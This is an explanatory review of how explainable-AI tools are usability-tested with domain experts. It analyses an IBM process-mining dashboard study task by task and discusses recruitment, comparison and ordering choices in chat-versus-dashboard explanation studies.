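# Testing the usability of explainable AI tools with domain experts: task accuracy, perceived difficulty and brief training

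## Explanation tools, domain experts and what usability means

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to show people why a model made a prediction. A predictive model takes in facts about a case and returns a number or a label, such as the probability that a borrower will default, the likely cost of an order, or "benign" or "malignant" for a scan. Many accurate models rely on computations too large for anyone to follow. An explanation tool is software that shows the reasons for a prediction in a dashboard, a chart or a chat. Its users are often domain experts, who are trained in the field where the model is used, such as medicine, banking or energy, but need not know machine learning. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 146 papers on the screens where people read explanations. Domain experts were the most common audience, in 48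 papers, ahead of non-experts in 38 and AI experts in 22.

Researchers test whether these experts can use the tools by giving participants a tool, a set of tasks and a rating form, as in a 2022 study of explanations in IBM's process-mining software.

### What an explanation adds to a prediction

Suppose a model predicts what it costs a company to handle a purchase order, and its average prediction is 10 euros. For one particular order it predicts 12. A feature attribution divides the difference among the inputs and gives each a signed share. Here the order is urgent, which adds 3, and the supplier is a familiar one, which removes 1:

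10 (average) + 3 (urgent) − 1 (familiar supplier) = 12 (prediction)

The most common method for computing the shares is SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations). Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found it to be the most frequent technique in 62 clinical studies. SHAP uses a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. The rule is needed because the size of a share can depend on which input enters the calculation first. If urgency enters first, it might raise the prediction from 10 to 13.5, and the supplier then lowers it to 12. If the supplier enters first, it lowers the prediction to 9.5, and urgency then raises it to 12. SHAP averages each input's effect over the two orders, so urgency's share is 3 (the average of 3.5 and 2.5) and the supplier's is −1 (the average of −1.5 and −0.5). The shares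 always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

The 3 describes the model, but a newcomer can easily misread it as a promise that dropping the urgent flag would save the company 3 euros. Other kinds of explanation come closer to showing what such a change would do. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the inputs that would have altered the prediction. For instance, the prediction would have been below 10 if the same order had contained two items instead of five. In a what-if explanation, the user chooses the change, by moving a slider or editing a field, and sees the new prediction. Both still show what the model would predict, which may differ from what would happen in the company.

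These are all local explanations, because each concerns one order. A global explanation summarises what drives the model's predictions overall, for example by averaging the size of each input's share over thousands of orders. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggested that the two serve different needs. A bank that must justify rejecting one loan application needs a local explanation, while someone looking for bias or scientific patterns needs a global one.

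Feature attribution is the most common type of explanation method in practice. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used explanation methods. About 71% had used feature attribution, with 16 different techniques among them, and half were explaining a model to domain experts outside machine learning. About 44% reported trouble understanding the results themselves or explaining them to end users.

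### Three kinds of expertise

In this literature, the word "expert" obscures the differences between domain knowledge, machine-learning knowledge and tool familiarity. A person can have plenty of any one of these and none of the others. Domain knowledge is knowledge of a field, such as a cardiologist's understanding of what a raised troponin level means for a patient. Machine-learning knowledge is an understanding of how models learn from data and what an attribution can and cannot show. Tool familiarity comes from earlier experience with the particular software under test, and includes knowing where the filter is and what a red bar means.

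Classifications of users have tended to be based on knowledge of machine learning. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) sorts the intended users of explanations into AI novices, data experts and AI experts, but these categories don't account for whether someone has used the software before. A person's AI background is relevant, since Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) reported that it affects how people perceive explanations, but it is a poor proxy for the rest of their background.

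Some studies separate domain knowledge from machine-learning knowledge. For the *Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms*, researchers recruited separate groups of experts in mycology (the study of fungi), students of data science and students of social science. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), an online experiment on explanations of credit decisions with 316 valid responses, participants rated their familiarity with AI and with the subject matter separately. About 71% rated their familiarity with AI systems below "moderate", and 81% did so for applying for a credit limit. If the researchers had asked only about AI, they would have missed that most participants also had little familiarity with the subject.

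Tool familiarity is easier to overlook, because nearly everyone testing new software starts without it. *XALIGN* (2026) tested a visual tool for examining predictions from meteorological data with only three people, all specialists in explainable AI, meteorology or both. They still received an introduction, a walkthrough of the functions and instruction in reading the charts, and the formal evaluation began only when each was satisfied that they understood the tool.

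### What usability means

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 user studies, borrows a definition from human-computer interaction and defines usability as the extent to which people can use a product to reach their goals successfully, efficiently and with satisfaction. Success, efficiency and satisfaction each have a usual measure.

Effectiveness is whether people reach their goal. Researchers measure it by task accuracy, the share of set questions that participants answer correctly with the tool. This measure is only useful to the extent that the questions resemble the participants' real work. Efficiency is how much effort people need to reach the goal, and its simplest measure is the time a task takes. Researchers measure satisfaction with participants' own ratings, which range from a single question about how hard a task was to standard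 questionnaires on clarity and ease of use.

These measures can disagree, so a study needs more than one. Rong and colleagues distinguished subjective understanding (people say that they understand the model) from objective understanding (people can, for instance, predict what the model will do). Across their studies, explanations had positive effects on subjective understanding and mixed effects on objective understanding. A study that collects only ratings could therefore report a success that a test of accuracy would not confirm. Many studies nonetheless collect ratings. The papers that Cappuccio and colleagues reviewed measured trust most often (33 papers), followed by understandability (30) and usability, under that name (24). Task performance was measured in 14.

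### Tests with experts, with lay people and with nobody

Most researchers sort evaluations with a scheme from Doshi-Velez and Kim, which distinguishes three levels by who takes part and what they do.

| Level | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users, usually domain experts | The real task, or part of it |
| Human-grounded | Lay people | A simplified task |
| Functionally-grounded | None | A computed score that stands in for quality |

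In an application-grounded test, doctors might see an explanation while making diagnoses, and the researcher would check whether they caught more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim allowed for a shortened version, in which experts do a simpler or partial task, because it saves time and more experts will agree to take part. They also proposed a demanding baseline, which is how much human-written explanations help other people do the same task. This kind of evidence is the most direct and the most expensive. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 evaluation with cardiovascular healthcare professionals, attributes many earlier studies' reliance on lay participants and oversimplified tasks to the resources needed to work with experts. Comparisons between kinds of explanation are even rarer. Another 2026 study, *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, compared attribution, counterfactual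 and rule-based explanations in tests with clinicians. Several earlier studies with clinicians had each tested only one kind.

Recruiting experts does not alone make a test application-grounded. A cardiologist who comments on a chart in an interview is a real user, but she is not treating anyone, and her comments are weak evidence of whether the chart would improve her decisions.

Human-grounded tests leave out the professional setting so that researchers can recruit more participants and control the conditions more tightly. In one common format, forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Participants may also choose the better of two explanations, or say what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) asked 200 participants to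 predict the decisions of a simulated AI on artificial time series, where domain knowledge could not help them. The explanations were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Exploratory analyses showed that some participants predicted the decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' self-ratings tracked their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. The design isolates the effect of the explanation but excludes the knowledge a domain expert would use to interpret it.

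Functionally-grounded evaluation needs no participants. The researcher computes a property expected of a good explanation, such as how few inputs it mentions or how closely it matches the model's behaviour (its faithfulness, or fidelity). *Explainability in action* (2026) applied six such metrics to explanations of models trained on public healthcare data, and left clinicians' task accuracy, completion times and ratings to future work. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this level of evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or the property being measured, though they also allowed it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. Their caution seems justified, because in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* some differences in the correctness of explanations did not affect how well people understood the AI.

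### How often researchers test with people

Most evaluations of explainable AI involve no human participants. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) reports a heavy skew towards such evaluations across eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025. The size of the skew depends greatly on which papers one counts and how one searches for human studies.

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports 128 papers that tested their explanations on people, or 0.7% of the 18,254 papers on explainable AI in its sample. The team worked with a professional librarian to find the sample in Scopus, a large database of research literature. They then searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "user interview" and "human evaluation", and read and scored the 253 papers that remained. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the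 team works, that they had expected 30% or 40%.

The figure is best treated as a minimum. The second search did not include the phrase "user study", probably the most common name for such work, and nobody read the 18,000 papers it screened out. Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share only to 7%. Some undercount is likely, because Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) found 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many. That would be about 3% of the same 18,254 papers, though the two collections may not overlap.

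The newest general count, from July 2026, gives a higher share for a narrower group of papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 explainability papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading machine-learning conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024. About 11% included a user study, while 56% tested faithfulness. The share with a user study was between 19% and 20% in smaller samples from the 2025 meetings of CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language processing). In an older count, Nauta and colleagues found a similar share, one in five, among 300 papers from top AI conferences.

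The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to read the papers for the 2026 count. They checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, but the 25 covered 20 different questions, so very few can have been about user studies. The count also excluded human-computer interaction conferences, where tests with people are more common. The 11% figure is therefore a fair estimate for machine-learning research but probably too low for the field as a whole.

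Medicine does somewhat better, at least on a generous definition. Abbas and colleagues found that 18 of their 62 clinical studies (29%) reported physician feedback, usability testing or a pilot deployment. The September 2026 review *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* found that clinicians or other experts had looked over the explanations in 28 of 61 studies, but only two studies had assessed usability.

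Existing human studies are often weak. According to Pičulin and colleagues, most of the 607 papers they examined lacked basics such as a baseline for comparison, and most of the studies were far removed from real users and conditions of use. Among the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not give the number of participants, and many did not report the participants' expertise. Several relied on two or three domain experts, and many recruited college students to test tools meant for doctors, pilots or security analysts. Many evaluations essentially just asked participants whether they found the method explainable, yes or no.

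## Testing explanations in IBM's process-mining software

Process mining uses the event logs kept by an organisation's computer systems to reconstruct how its work proceeds. Each log entry records an activity and the case it belongs to. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Process-Aware Recommender Systems* (2021), the three main branches of process mining are discovering a model of the process from the log, checking how far a model and the log agree, and adding information to the model, such as where cases are delayed.

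Some process-mining software also predicts the outcomes of unfinished cases, such as their duration or cost. In early 2022 there was very little evidence on whether process analysts, who use this software, could understand explanations of the predictions. In *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring*, Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues (2022) had found that analysts could mostly follow explanation charts, though people with and without machine-learning experience read and used them differently. That study had only eight participants and did not use a commercial product. In *An Explainable Decision Support System for Predictive Process Analytics*, Galanti, de Leoni and colleagues (2022) then tested a module of IBM's Process Mining suite with 20 people. Two of the seven authors, including Galanti, worked at IBM, and the other five were at the University of Padua.

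The study remained unusual for some time. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (Chae, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviewed user evaluations of explanations in this field and found only these two. IBM's *Exploring Analytics widgets*, a help page for version 1.15.0 of the software, lists the "Influencers & Predictions" panel that participants used, but IBM notes in its migration guide that predictive analytics is unavailable in the newer NextGen edition.

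### The dashboard

The tasks concerned how an Italian bank closes customers' accounts. Either the customer or the bank can request a closure, and some cases need a director's authorisation or have to go back for correction. A machine-learning model predicts the total cost of each running case. It uses CatBoost, a method that builds many decision trees in sequence. On completed cases not used in training, its predictions were off by 0.92 euros on average. The team had started with a neural network of similar accuracy. They switched because CatBoost trained 20 to 30 times faster, according to *Integration of an Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring System into IBM Process Mining*, a short paper from 2021.

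The dashboard has four panels. An overview in the top left gives the number of running cases and their average cost and duration, and a pie chart below it shows how many cases the model predicts will cost too much. A table in the bottom right lists the running cases, each with its cost so far, its predicted total cost and the difference between that prediction and the average. The bar chart in the top right shows the explanations, which are called influencers in the software.

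An influencer is a case attribute with a particular value, such as "closure type = Bank Recess", the label for a closure that the bank itself requests. The software computes the influencer's SHAP share in each running case that has that value, then averages the shares. The influencer's bar extends to the right if the average is positive, meaning that the influencer raises the predicted cost, and to the left if the average is negative. Darker bars represent influencers found in more running cases.

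The bar for closures that the bank requests is dark, meaning that this influencer is common, and the average share of −2.12 euros means that it lowers the predicted cost by that amount on average. This makes sense to anyone who knows the process, because the director does not need to evaluate the request carefully in most of these cases, and a director's time costs more than other employees' time. Galanti and colleagues say the bar means that the total cost itself falls by 2.12 euros relative to the average, but the share concerns only the prediction.

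Clicking on a case opens a similar bar chart for that case alone, so the dashboard offers both global and local explanations. An earlier version showed local explanations in a table, but business users told the team in interviews that they preferred a uniform view. Because a separate bar for every possible cost would be useless, the software groups numerical values into ranges, using a decision tree to set the boundaries. Participants later had more trouble with the resulting influencers, such as "Current Cost > 18.82", than with anything else on the screen.

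### Participants and procedure

Of the 20 participants, 13 were employees of an international IT services company, five were master's or doctoral students in data science or a related field, and two were both. Half were women, and the average age was 31. All knew something about process mining, the students from a course and the employees from their work. They rated their own knowledge at 3.5 out of 5 on average, but the ratings varied widely (standard deviation 1.36). Eighteen had used process-mining tools before, but none had used the predictive module.

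The participants were therefore experts in analysing processes, or becoming so, but new to the tool being tested. Only some already knew other parts of IBM's suite and its visual conventions. None of them worked for the bank, so the test could not show how the explanations would seem to bank staff who close accounts.

Each session was in the participant's preferred language, Italian or English. After answering questions about their background, participants watched an 8-minute video on the module's structure and main functions. They then worked through 18 tasks in the module and rated each one immediately afterwards from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). At the end they filled in two standard questionnaires. The Post-Study System Usability Questionnaire (PSSUQ) has 19 statements about satisfaction with a system, rated from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), so a lower score is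 better. The User Experience Questionnaire (UEQ) has 26 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "boring" and "exciting", and gives six scores, each from −3 to +3.

All participants used the same module with the same explanations, so the study could measure how well they read the explanations, but not whether they would have done worse without them or better with another kind. No task required participants to say what they would do about an expensive case. Chae and colleagues later partly addressed both gaps by asking 179 participants to accept or reject loan applications before and after seeing an explanation. Depending on the group, the explanation was a feature attribution, a set of rules or a counterfactual. The researchers also told some participants that the model was 96% accurate and others that it was 63% accurate. Both the kind of explanation and the stated accuracy had significant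 effects.

### The 18 tasks

Thirteen of the tasks concerned influencers. The first five were about costs and predictions elsewhere on the dashboard.

| Task | What participants had to find or explain | Mean accuracy (0–1) | Mean difficulty (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meaning of the average completed cost | 0.83 | 2.10 |
| 2 | Number of cases predicted to cost more than average | 0.95 | 2.25 |
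| 3 | Current cost of one particular case | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 4 | Predicted total cost of that case | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 5 | Meaning of the column "Expected vs AVG (Target)" | 0.70 | 2.75 |
| 6 | Strongest influencer in the case | 0.95 | 2.70 |
| 7 | Whether it raises or lowers the prediction | 0.90 | 2.25 |
| 8 | Size of its effect | 0.90 | 2.10 |
| 9 | Average effect of closure by the bank | 0.88 | 2.60 |
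| 10 | Number of cases with that influencer | 1.00 | 1.95 |
| 11 | Whether a "Network Adjustment Requested" affects the prediction | 0.95 | 2.10 |
| 12 | Size of its effect | 0.85 | 1.85 |
| 13 | Most frequent influencer | 0.70 | 2.45 |
| 14 | Strongest influencer after sorting by median | 0.90 | 2.80 |
| 15 | Meaning of the bar for "Back-Office Adjustment Requested" | 0.75 | 2.50 |
| 16 | Two strongest influencers among closures by the bank | 0.80 | 3.10 |
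| 17 | Meaning of the bar for "Current Cost > 18.82" | 0.58 | 3.55 |
| 18 | Most frequent influencer among completed cases | 0.80 | 2.55 |

Participants earned one point for a correct answer and half a point for a partly correct one, such as naming only one of two influencers. Mean accuracy was 0.86, or about 15.4 points out of 18. The mean difficulty rating was 2.39, between "easy" and "neither easy nor difficult".

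Galanti and colleagues concluded that the module explains its predictions in a form that is "effective and efficient for process analysts". The accuracy scores support "effective", if it means that people who know process mining can find and read most of the information after a short video. The evidence for "efficient" is weaker, because the paper reports no completion times and only participants' ratings support the claim.

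Participants could also answer accurately without finding the explanations plausible. Tasks 11 and 12, for example, concern a "Network Adjustment Requested", which task 11 describes as reworking a file after an error. One would expect rework to make a case more expensive, and in the paper's appendix this influencer does raise the predicted cost, by about 2 euros. On the dashboard illustrated in the paper, however, it lowers the predicted cost by 2.99 euros. The difference may arise because the dashboard covers running cases and the appendix covers completed ones, but the authors do not discuss it. They also did not ask participants whether the direction of the bar surprised them, although domain experts are well placed to notice it.

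### The three weakest tasks

Accuracy was lowest on tasks 5, 13 and 17, and the authors had a different diagnosis for each.

In Task 5, participants had to say what the column "Expected vs AVG (Target)" represents. It shows the difference between a case's predicted cost and the average cost. The prediction is in the same table, but the average is in the overview panel on the other side of the screen. Galanti and colleagues thought this separation probably caused the mistakes. They planned to add a tooltip, a short note that appears when the user points at the column.

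They also considered the problem unrelated to the explanations, because the column displays a prediction. But it seems at least partly related, because a case's SHAP values add up to roughly the number in that column. Someone who does not understand the column may still be able to tell which bar is longest, but will have trouble saying what the bars jointly explain.

In Task 13, participants had to identify the most frequent influencer by finding the darkest bar. Fourteen succeeded, and five of the six who did not had never used IBM Process Mining. The authors linked this to inexperience with the suite, because other parts of it also use darker colours for more frequent items, such as the most common activities in a process diagram. People who had used the suite could apply this convention to the new chart, while newcomers had to learn it from the video or work it out.

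The results of task 10 fit this diagnosis. All 20 participants could say how many cases had a particular influencer, so they could find a frequency when the question pointed them to the right bar. The comparison between newcomers and experienced users is harder to interpret because the paper does not report how many of the 20 had never used the suite. If six were newcomers, five of them failed, compared with one of the other 14, which would be a striking difference. If 15 were newcomers, a third of them failed, compared with a fifth of the others, and in a group this small that difference could easily be chance. A high number is more likely, because the paper describes most participants as not particularly familiar with the tool.

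Task 17 had both the lowest accuracy, 0.58, and the highest difficulty rating, 3.55. Participants had to explain what the bar for "Current Cost > 18.82" meant for a case. Current cost is what the case has cost so far. It was not in the bank's original event log, and the developers had added it to make the predictions more accurate. Participants therefore saw one cost in euros used to explain another. The bar means roughly that the case has already cost more than 18.82 euros, and that this changes the predicted total cost by the amount shown. One participant commented that the influencer's meaning was unclear because it was itself a cost. Another found it hard to relate the cost influencers to those based on process attributes, and would have preferred to analyse them separately.

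The researchers planned to do this, with one view for attributes from the original log, another for those the developers added, and tooltips to explain the added ones. Of the three weak tasks, they counted only this one as a problem with the explanations themselves. The colour coding in task 13 is arguably also a problem with the explanations, because it is part of the explanation chart and shows information that bar length does not.

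### Questionnaire scores

On the PSSUQ, the module scored 2.83 overall, where 1 is the best possible score and 7 the worst. The three subscales were close together:

- System Usefulness: 2.70
- Information Quality: 3.07
- Interface Quality: 2.82

Galanti and colleagues judged all four scores to be within the normal range for such products and concluded that there were no critical problems. But Interface Quality was slightly worse than the range they quote, 2.28 to 2.71.

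They compared the module's UEQ scores with a benchmark of 452 studies of other products, including business software, web pages and online shops.

| UEQ scale | What it concerns | Mean (−3 to +3) | Standard deviation | Place in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | Overall impression | 1.45 | 1.06 | Above average |
| Perspicuity | Whether the product is easy to understand and learn | 1.24 | 1.20 | Below average |
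| Efficiency | Whether people can do tasks without needless effort | 1.71 | 1.16 | Good |
| Dependability | Whether people feel in control | 1.49 | 0.94 | Good |
| Stimulation | Whether the product is exciting and motivating | 1.55 | 0.99 | Good |
| Novelty | Whether the product is innovative | 1.10 | 1.26 | Above average |

Perspicuity was the only scale on which the module fell below average, and only slightly. The perspicuity score of 1.24 was higher than the novelty score, but products in the benchmark tend to score higher on perspicuity than on novelty. The score was still positive, so participants generally found the module clear, though less so than people find many other products.

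This is an awkward result for an explanation tool, which is meant to make things clear. It would help to know which adjectives lowered the score, since "hard to learn" and "confusing" would call for different remedies. The paper's appendix gives the answers to all 26 word pairs only as a chart that combines participants who had used IBM's suite with those who had not.

### Newness as the authors' explanation

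Galanti and colleagues gave two slightly different explanations for the perspicuity score. In the results, they wrote that it "could be due to" most participants not being particularly familiar with the process-mining tool. In their concluding remarks, they were more confident and called it "likely related to" participants encountering the framework for the first time. They recommended a training phase beforehand in both places, and specified a short one in the concluding remarks.

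Checking the two versions would require different comparisons. The researchers knew who had used IBM's suite, because they had divided participants that way to analyse task 13. They could have compared the two groups' perspicuity ratings, although with 20 people the result would have been rough. But all the participants were new to the predictive module, so the study had no experienced users of it to compare them with.

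The recommendation to provide training raises a similar difficulty, because participants gave the low rating after watching an 8-minute training video on the module's structure and functions. A longer or more practical introduction might have worked better, but to find out, the researchers would have needed to give one to another group, or collect ratings again once the participants had more experience.

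The researchers thought newness probably explained the score. They suggested that a short training phase would help, but did not test this. *Explainable Predictive and Prescriptive Process Analytics of Customizable Business KPIs*, Galanti's 2023 doctoral thesis, repeated both points with the same figures and no follow-up experiment.

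## Recruiting experts and arranging a fair comparison

The IBM study did not include a comparison, so it could not show whether one explanation tool suits experts better than another. The fairness of a comparison depends largely on what researchers decide before anyone sees the tool: whom to recruit and how many, what to compare the tool with, which version people use first, and whether to supervise them.

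Two 2026 studies of the Explainability Assistant, a chat-based tool, illustrate these choices. Users type a question, such as which input contributed most to a prediction. A language model picks a suitable function from a list of 20 and fills in the details, such as the patient's number. The software runs the function and displays the result. Both studies compared the chat with the Explainer Dashboard, an open-source program in which users find the same kinds of explanation by clicking through tabs and moving sliders.

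*Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) used the two tools to explain forecasts of a commercial building's hourly energy consumption. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) used them to explain predictions of heart disease.

| | Energy study | Healthcare study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 3 | 5 of the 10 recruited |
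| Background | Professionals with 10–20 years in the energy sector | Healthcare professionals and students |
| Questions per tool | 5 | 6 |
| Order of the tools | Dashboard first for everyone | Varied between participants |
| Setting | Online form, unsupervised | Online form, unsupervised |
| Follow-up interviews | None | 3 participants |

### Who counts as an expert

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) distinguished formal knowledge from education, practical knowledge from experience, and personal knowledge, such as a patient's knowledge of an illness. Of the 82 studies in the review, 75 had participants with formal medical knowledge, and 56 included people with extensive practical knowledge. By these definitions, the energy specialists had plenty of practical knowledge, while the healthcare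 participants, who included a final-year medical student and several master's students, had mainly formal knowledge.

The three energy specialists rated their knowledge of machine learning from intermediate to expert, and Krjutškov and colleagues drew them from a small pool of people who already knew the models behind the building's energy management system. Many of the facility managers and building operators who might use such a tool would know much less about models, so high accuracy among these specialists is weak evidence that the tool would work for its wider audience.

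Papers often omit the details readers need to make this kind of judgement. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a 2025 review of 121 studies, found that only 57 reported participants' knowledge of the domain and only 34 reported their knowledge of AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends that researchers report domain, AI and data-analysis expertise, using more objective indicators of each. Suh and colleagues found that many papers also don't state participants' relationship to the authors, which matters because a colleague of the developers may already know the tool or want it to do well.

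Recruiting experts also matters less if the tasks don't need their expertise. Krjutškov and colleagues describe their questions as drawing on domain knowledge, but anyone who could operate the tools could probably answer the five in the questionnaire, even without experience in the energy sector. Participants had to give a prediction, the feature that contributed most to it, the effect of changing the indoor temperature to 20 degrees, the size of the prediction's error, and another example of how the prediction can change.

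### Nurses and physicians

Experts who work together can want different things from an explanation. Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026), in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, showed a mock-up to four physicians and four nurses from intensive care at a German university hospital. The mock-up was part of a planned system for recommending ventilator settings. The first level of the screen showed how certain the system was and warned of unusual input values. A second level gave more detail, including a list of the available inputs and a bar chart of the most important ones.

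Physicians and nurses met separately, partly so that the physicians would not influence the nurses. Each group discussed the explanations, answered comprehension questions together and chose its preferred version of each explanation. Participants then individually rated the versions their group had chosen.

Both groups liked the first level and answered the comprehension questions correctly, but the nurses were more critical of the second level. The physicians agreed that the list of inputs was understandable, appealing and suitable for everyday clinical work, while the nurses mostly disagreed or were neutral. However, the groups rated different versions of the list. The physicians had chosen the most detailed version and the nurses the most concise, which some nurses still found too detailed. Both groups mostly found the bar chart easy to understand, but the nurses tended to doubt that it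 suited their work.

Profession may not fully explain the difference. All four physicians had taken part in earlier stages of the design, whereas the nurses were new to the project. The nurses also received a longer introduction to AI and saw mock-ups that the researchers had refined after the physicians' session. Familiarity with the project could account for some of the difference. The difference probably did not arise because the physicians were more senior, since they were still residents and the nurses had at least nine years' experience in intensive care. Jung and colleagues suggest that future studies separate the effects of profession from those of training and experience. That would require some physicians who were new to the project and some nurses who knew it.

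### What to compare the tool with

The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* accepts two comparisons: one explanation method against another, and AI with explanations against AI without them. The first helps a developer choose between explanations, and the second tests whether explanations help at all.

The Explainability Assistant studies made a narrower comparison, between a chat and a dashboard. Both tools explained the same model with the same methods (SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if analysis), so that any difference would come from the interface. This is a sensible way to compare the two interfaces, but neither study could show whether people would have done just as well without explanations. The results also concern only one dashboard, an off-the-shelf one that the researchers compared with a chat they had developed themselves.

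*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) used a between-subjects design, in which each person tries only one version of the tool. Its 306 participants judged loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice, without explanations. Another also had a dashboard, and three had different versions of a chat.

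The groups with explanations agreed with the AI in 85% to 89% of their final decisions, compared with 74% in the group without. They were not significantly more accurate (63% to 67%, compared with 62%). When participants had been right at first and the AI was wrong, those without explanations kept their own answer 57% of the time, compared with 29% of the time with the dashboard and 11% to 26% with the chats. A study that compared only the chats and the dashboard would have missed most of this effect.

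Tests by He and colleagues did not support the hypothesis that a chat improves understanding compared with a dashboard, although their abstract reports that it can. Participants whose chat ran on a large language model were significantly worse than dashboard users at identifying the features that influenced the AI's output.

### Which tool comes first

Experts are scarce, so researchers often use a within-subjects design, in which each person tries every version of the tool. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, note that this yields several observations per participant, which helps when the population is small or hard to recruit. It also lets researchers compare people with themselves, so that one unusually able participant does not skew the result. However, using the first tool can change how people perform on the second, since they may improve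 with practice or get tired.

Suppose people would score 80% with either a dashboard or a chat tool, but practice adds 6 points to their score on whichever they use second. If everyone starts with the dashboard, they average 80% with it and 86% with the chat tool, even though the tools are equally good. Counterbalancing removes this false difference by varying the order. If half the participants start with each tool, the average is 83% for both.

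In the energy study, everyone used the dashboard before the chat. The three specialists answered five questions with each tool, scoring 93% on the dashboard and 100% on the chat. That gap corresponds to one answer out of 15, and practice alone could easily explain it. All three also rated the chat 5 out of 5 for ease of use. Krjutškov and colleagues acknowledge that the order may have inflated both accuracy and ratings for the chat.

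Researchers sometimes fix the order deliberately. In *PILOT* (2025), ten people tried three ways of controlling a social media feed, and all of them began with the simplest because the researchers feared that seeing a richer version first would change how people judged it. They varied the order of the other two and acknowledged that order effects remained. Krjutškov and colleagues give no such reason for putting the dashboard first, and they recommend counterbalancing in future studies.

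Counterbalancing works only if using each tool first affects scores on the other equally. Suppose starting with the dashboard adds 10 points to later chat scores, because the dashboard shows people everything they can ask about, while starting with the chat adds only 2 points to later dashboard scores. If people would score 80% on either tool without practice, the chat then averages 85% and the dashboard 81%. Ho and Min point out that researchers often cannot verify in advance that the effects are equal. One safeguard is to compare only scores on the tool each person used first, but this discards half the data.

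Barbu and colleagues did vary the order in the healthcare study, but each tool had its own set of questions. Everyone asked the chat about patient 39 and looked up patient 55 on the dashboard. If patient 55 was harder to interpret, the dashboard would look worse for reasons unrelated to its design. The first question was also about the model on the chat but about the dataset on the dashboard.

Researchers can avoid this by rotating the material as well as the tools. In *Ptolemy* (2026), a study of software for exploring data, 12 people each used three interfaces. Two people followed each of the six possible orders, so every interface came first, second and third equally often. The researchers also rotated three datasets so that no interface was consistently paired with the same dataset.

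### Unsupervised sessions and discarded responses

Participants in both Explainability Assistant studies filled in an online form whenever it suited them. This makes it easier for busy professionals to take part, but the researchers could not watch how the energy specialists looked for answers or ask them to think aloud.

The problem was worse in the healthcare study, where Barbu and colleagues discarded five of the ten submissions because they showed signs of "malicious AI assistance" or other dishonest participation motivated by the payment, a 25-euro gift card. They do not say which signs counted, or whether they set the criteria before seeing the answers. With so few participants, the choice of criteria could affect the results. For example, if an oddly wrong answer made a submission look suspicious, discarding it would also have raised the accuracy scores. The exclusions also affected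 the counterbalancing, since five people cannot be split evenly between two orders.

Online experiments usually screen out careless participants with attention checks, questions that anyone reading properly should pass. Researchers can set the exclusion rule in advance and recruit extra people to replace those who fail. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing, needed about 179 lay participants, recruited 209 and kept 180. Studies of experts can seldom recruit extra participants in this way.

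Researchers can also supervise only some of the participants. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians completed an online survey, two of them while thinking aloud in an interview. The researchers could hear how those two reached their answers without scheduling sessions with everyone.

### Accuracy and ratings in the healthcare study

The fourth of the six questions in each set was whether the feature that contributed most was meaningful to the participant, so it had no single right answer. The five remaining participants answered the other questions as follows.

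| Question | Chat | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the model (chat) or dataset (dashboard) | 4 correct, 1 wrong | 2 substantive, 1 fragmentary, 2 "can't find" |
| What does the model predict for this patient? | 5 correct | 5 correct |
| Which feature contributed most to this prediction? | 4 gave the top local feature | 5 gave the top global feature |
| What happens if one feature changes? | 5 correct | 5 correct |
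| What else would change the prediction? | 5 substantive | 4 substantive, 1 gave up |

Only one description on the chat was wrong. It named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the conversation, instead of the decision tree that made the predictions. Someone who confuses the two would have trouble judging how reliable a prediction is.

The largest difference was on the question about which feature was most important for one patient. This called for a local explanation, but on the dashboard, all five participants named thalassemia status, the most important feature for the model overall. Barbu and colleagues attribute this to the dashboard's layout, which puts local and global charts side by side, whereas the chat answers about the patient under discussion.

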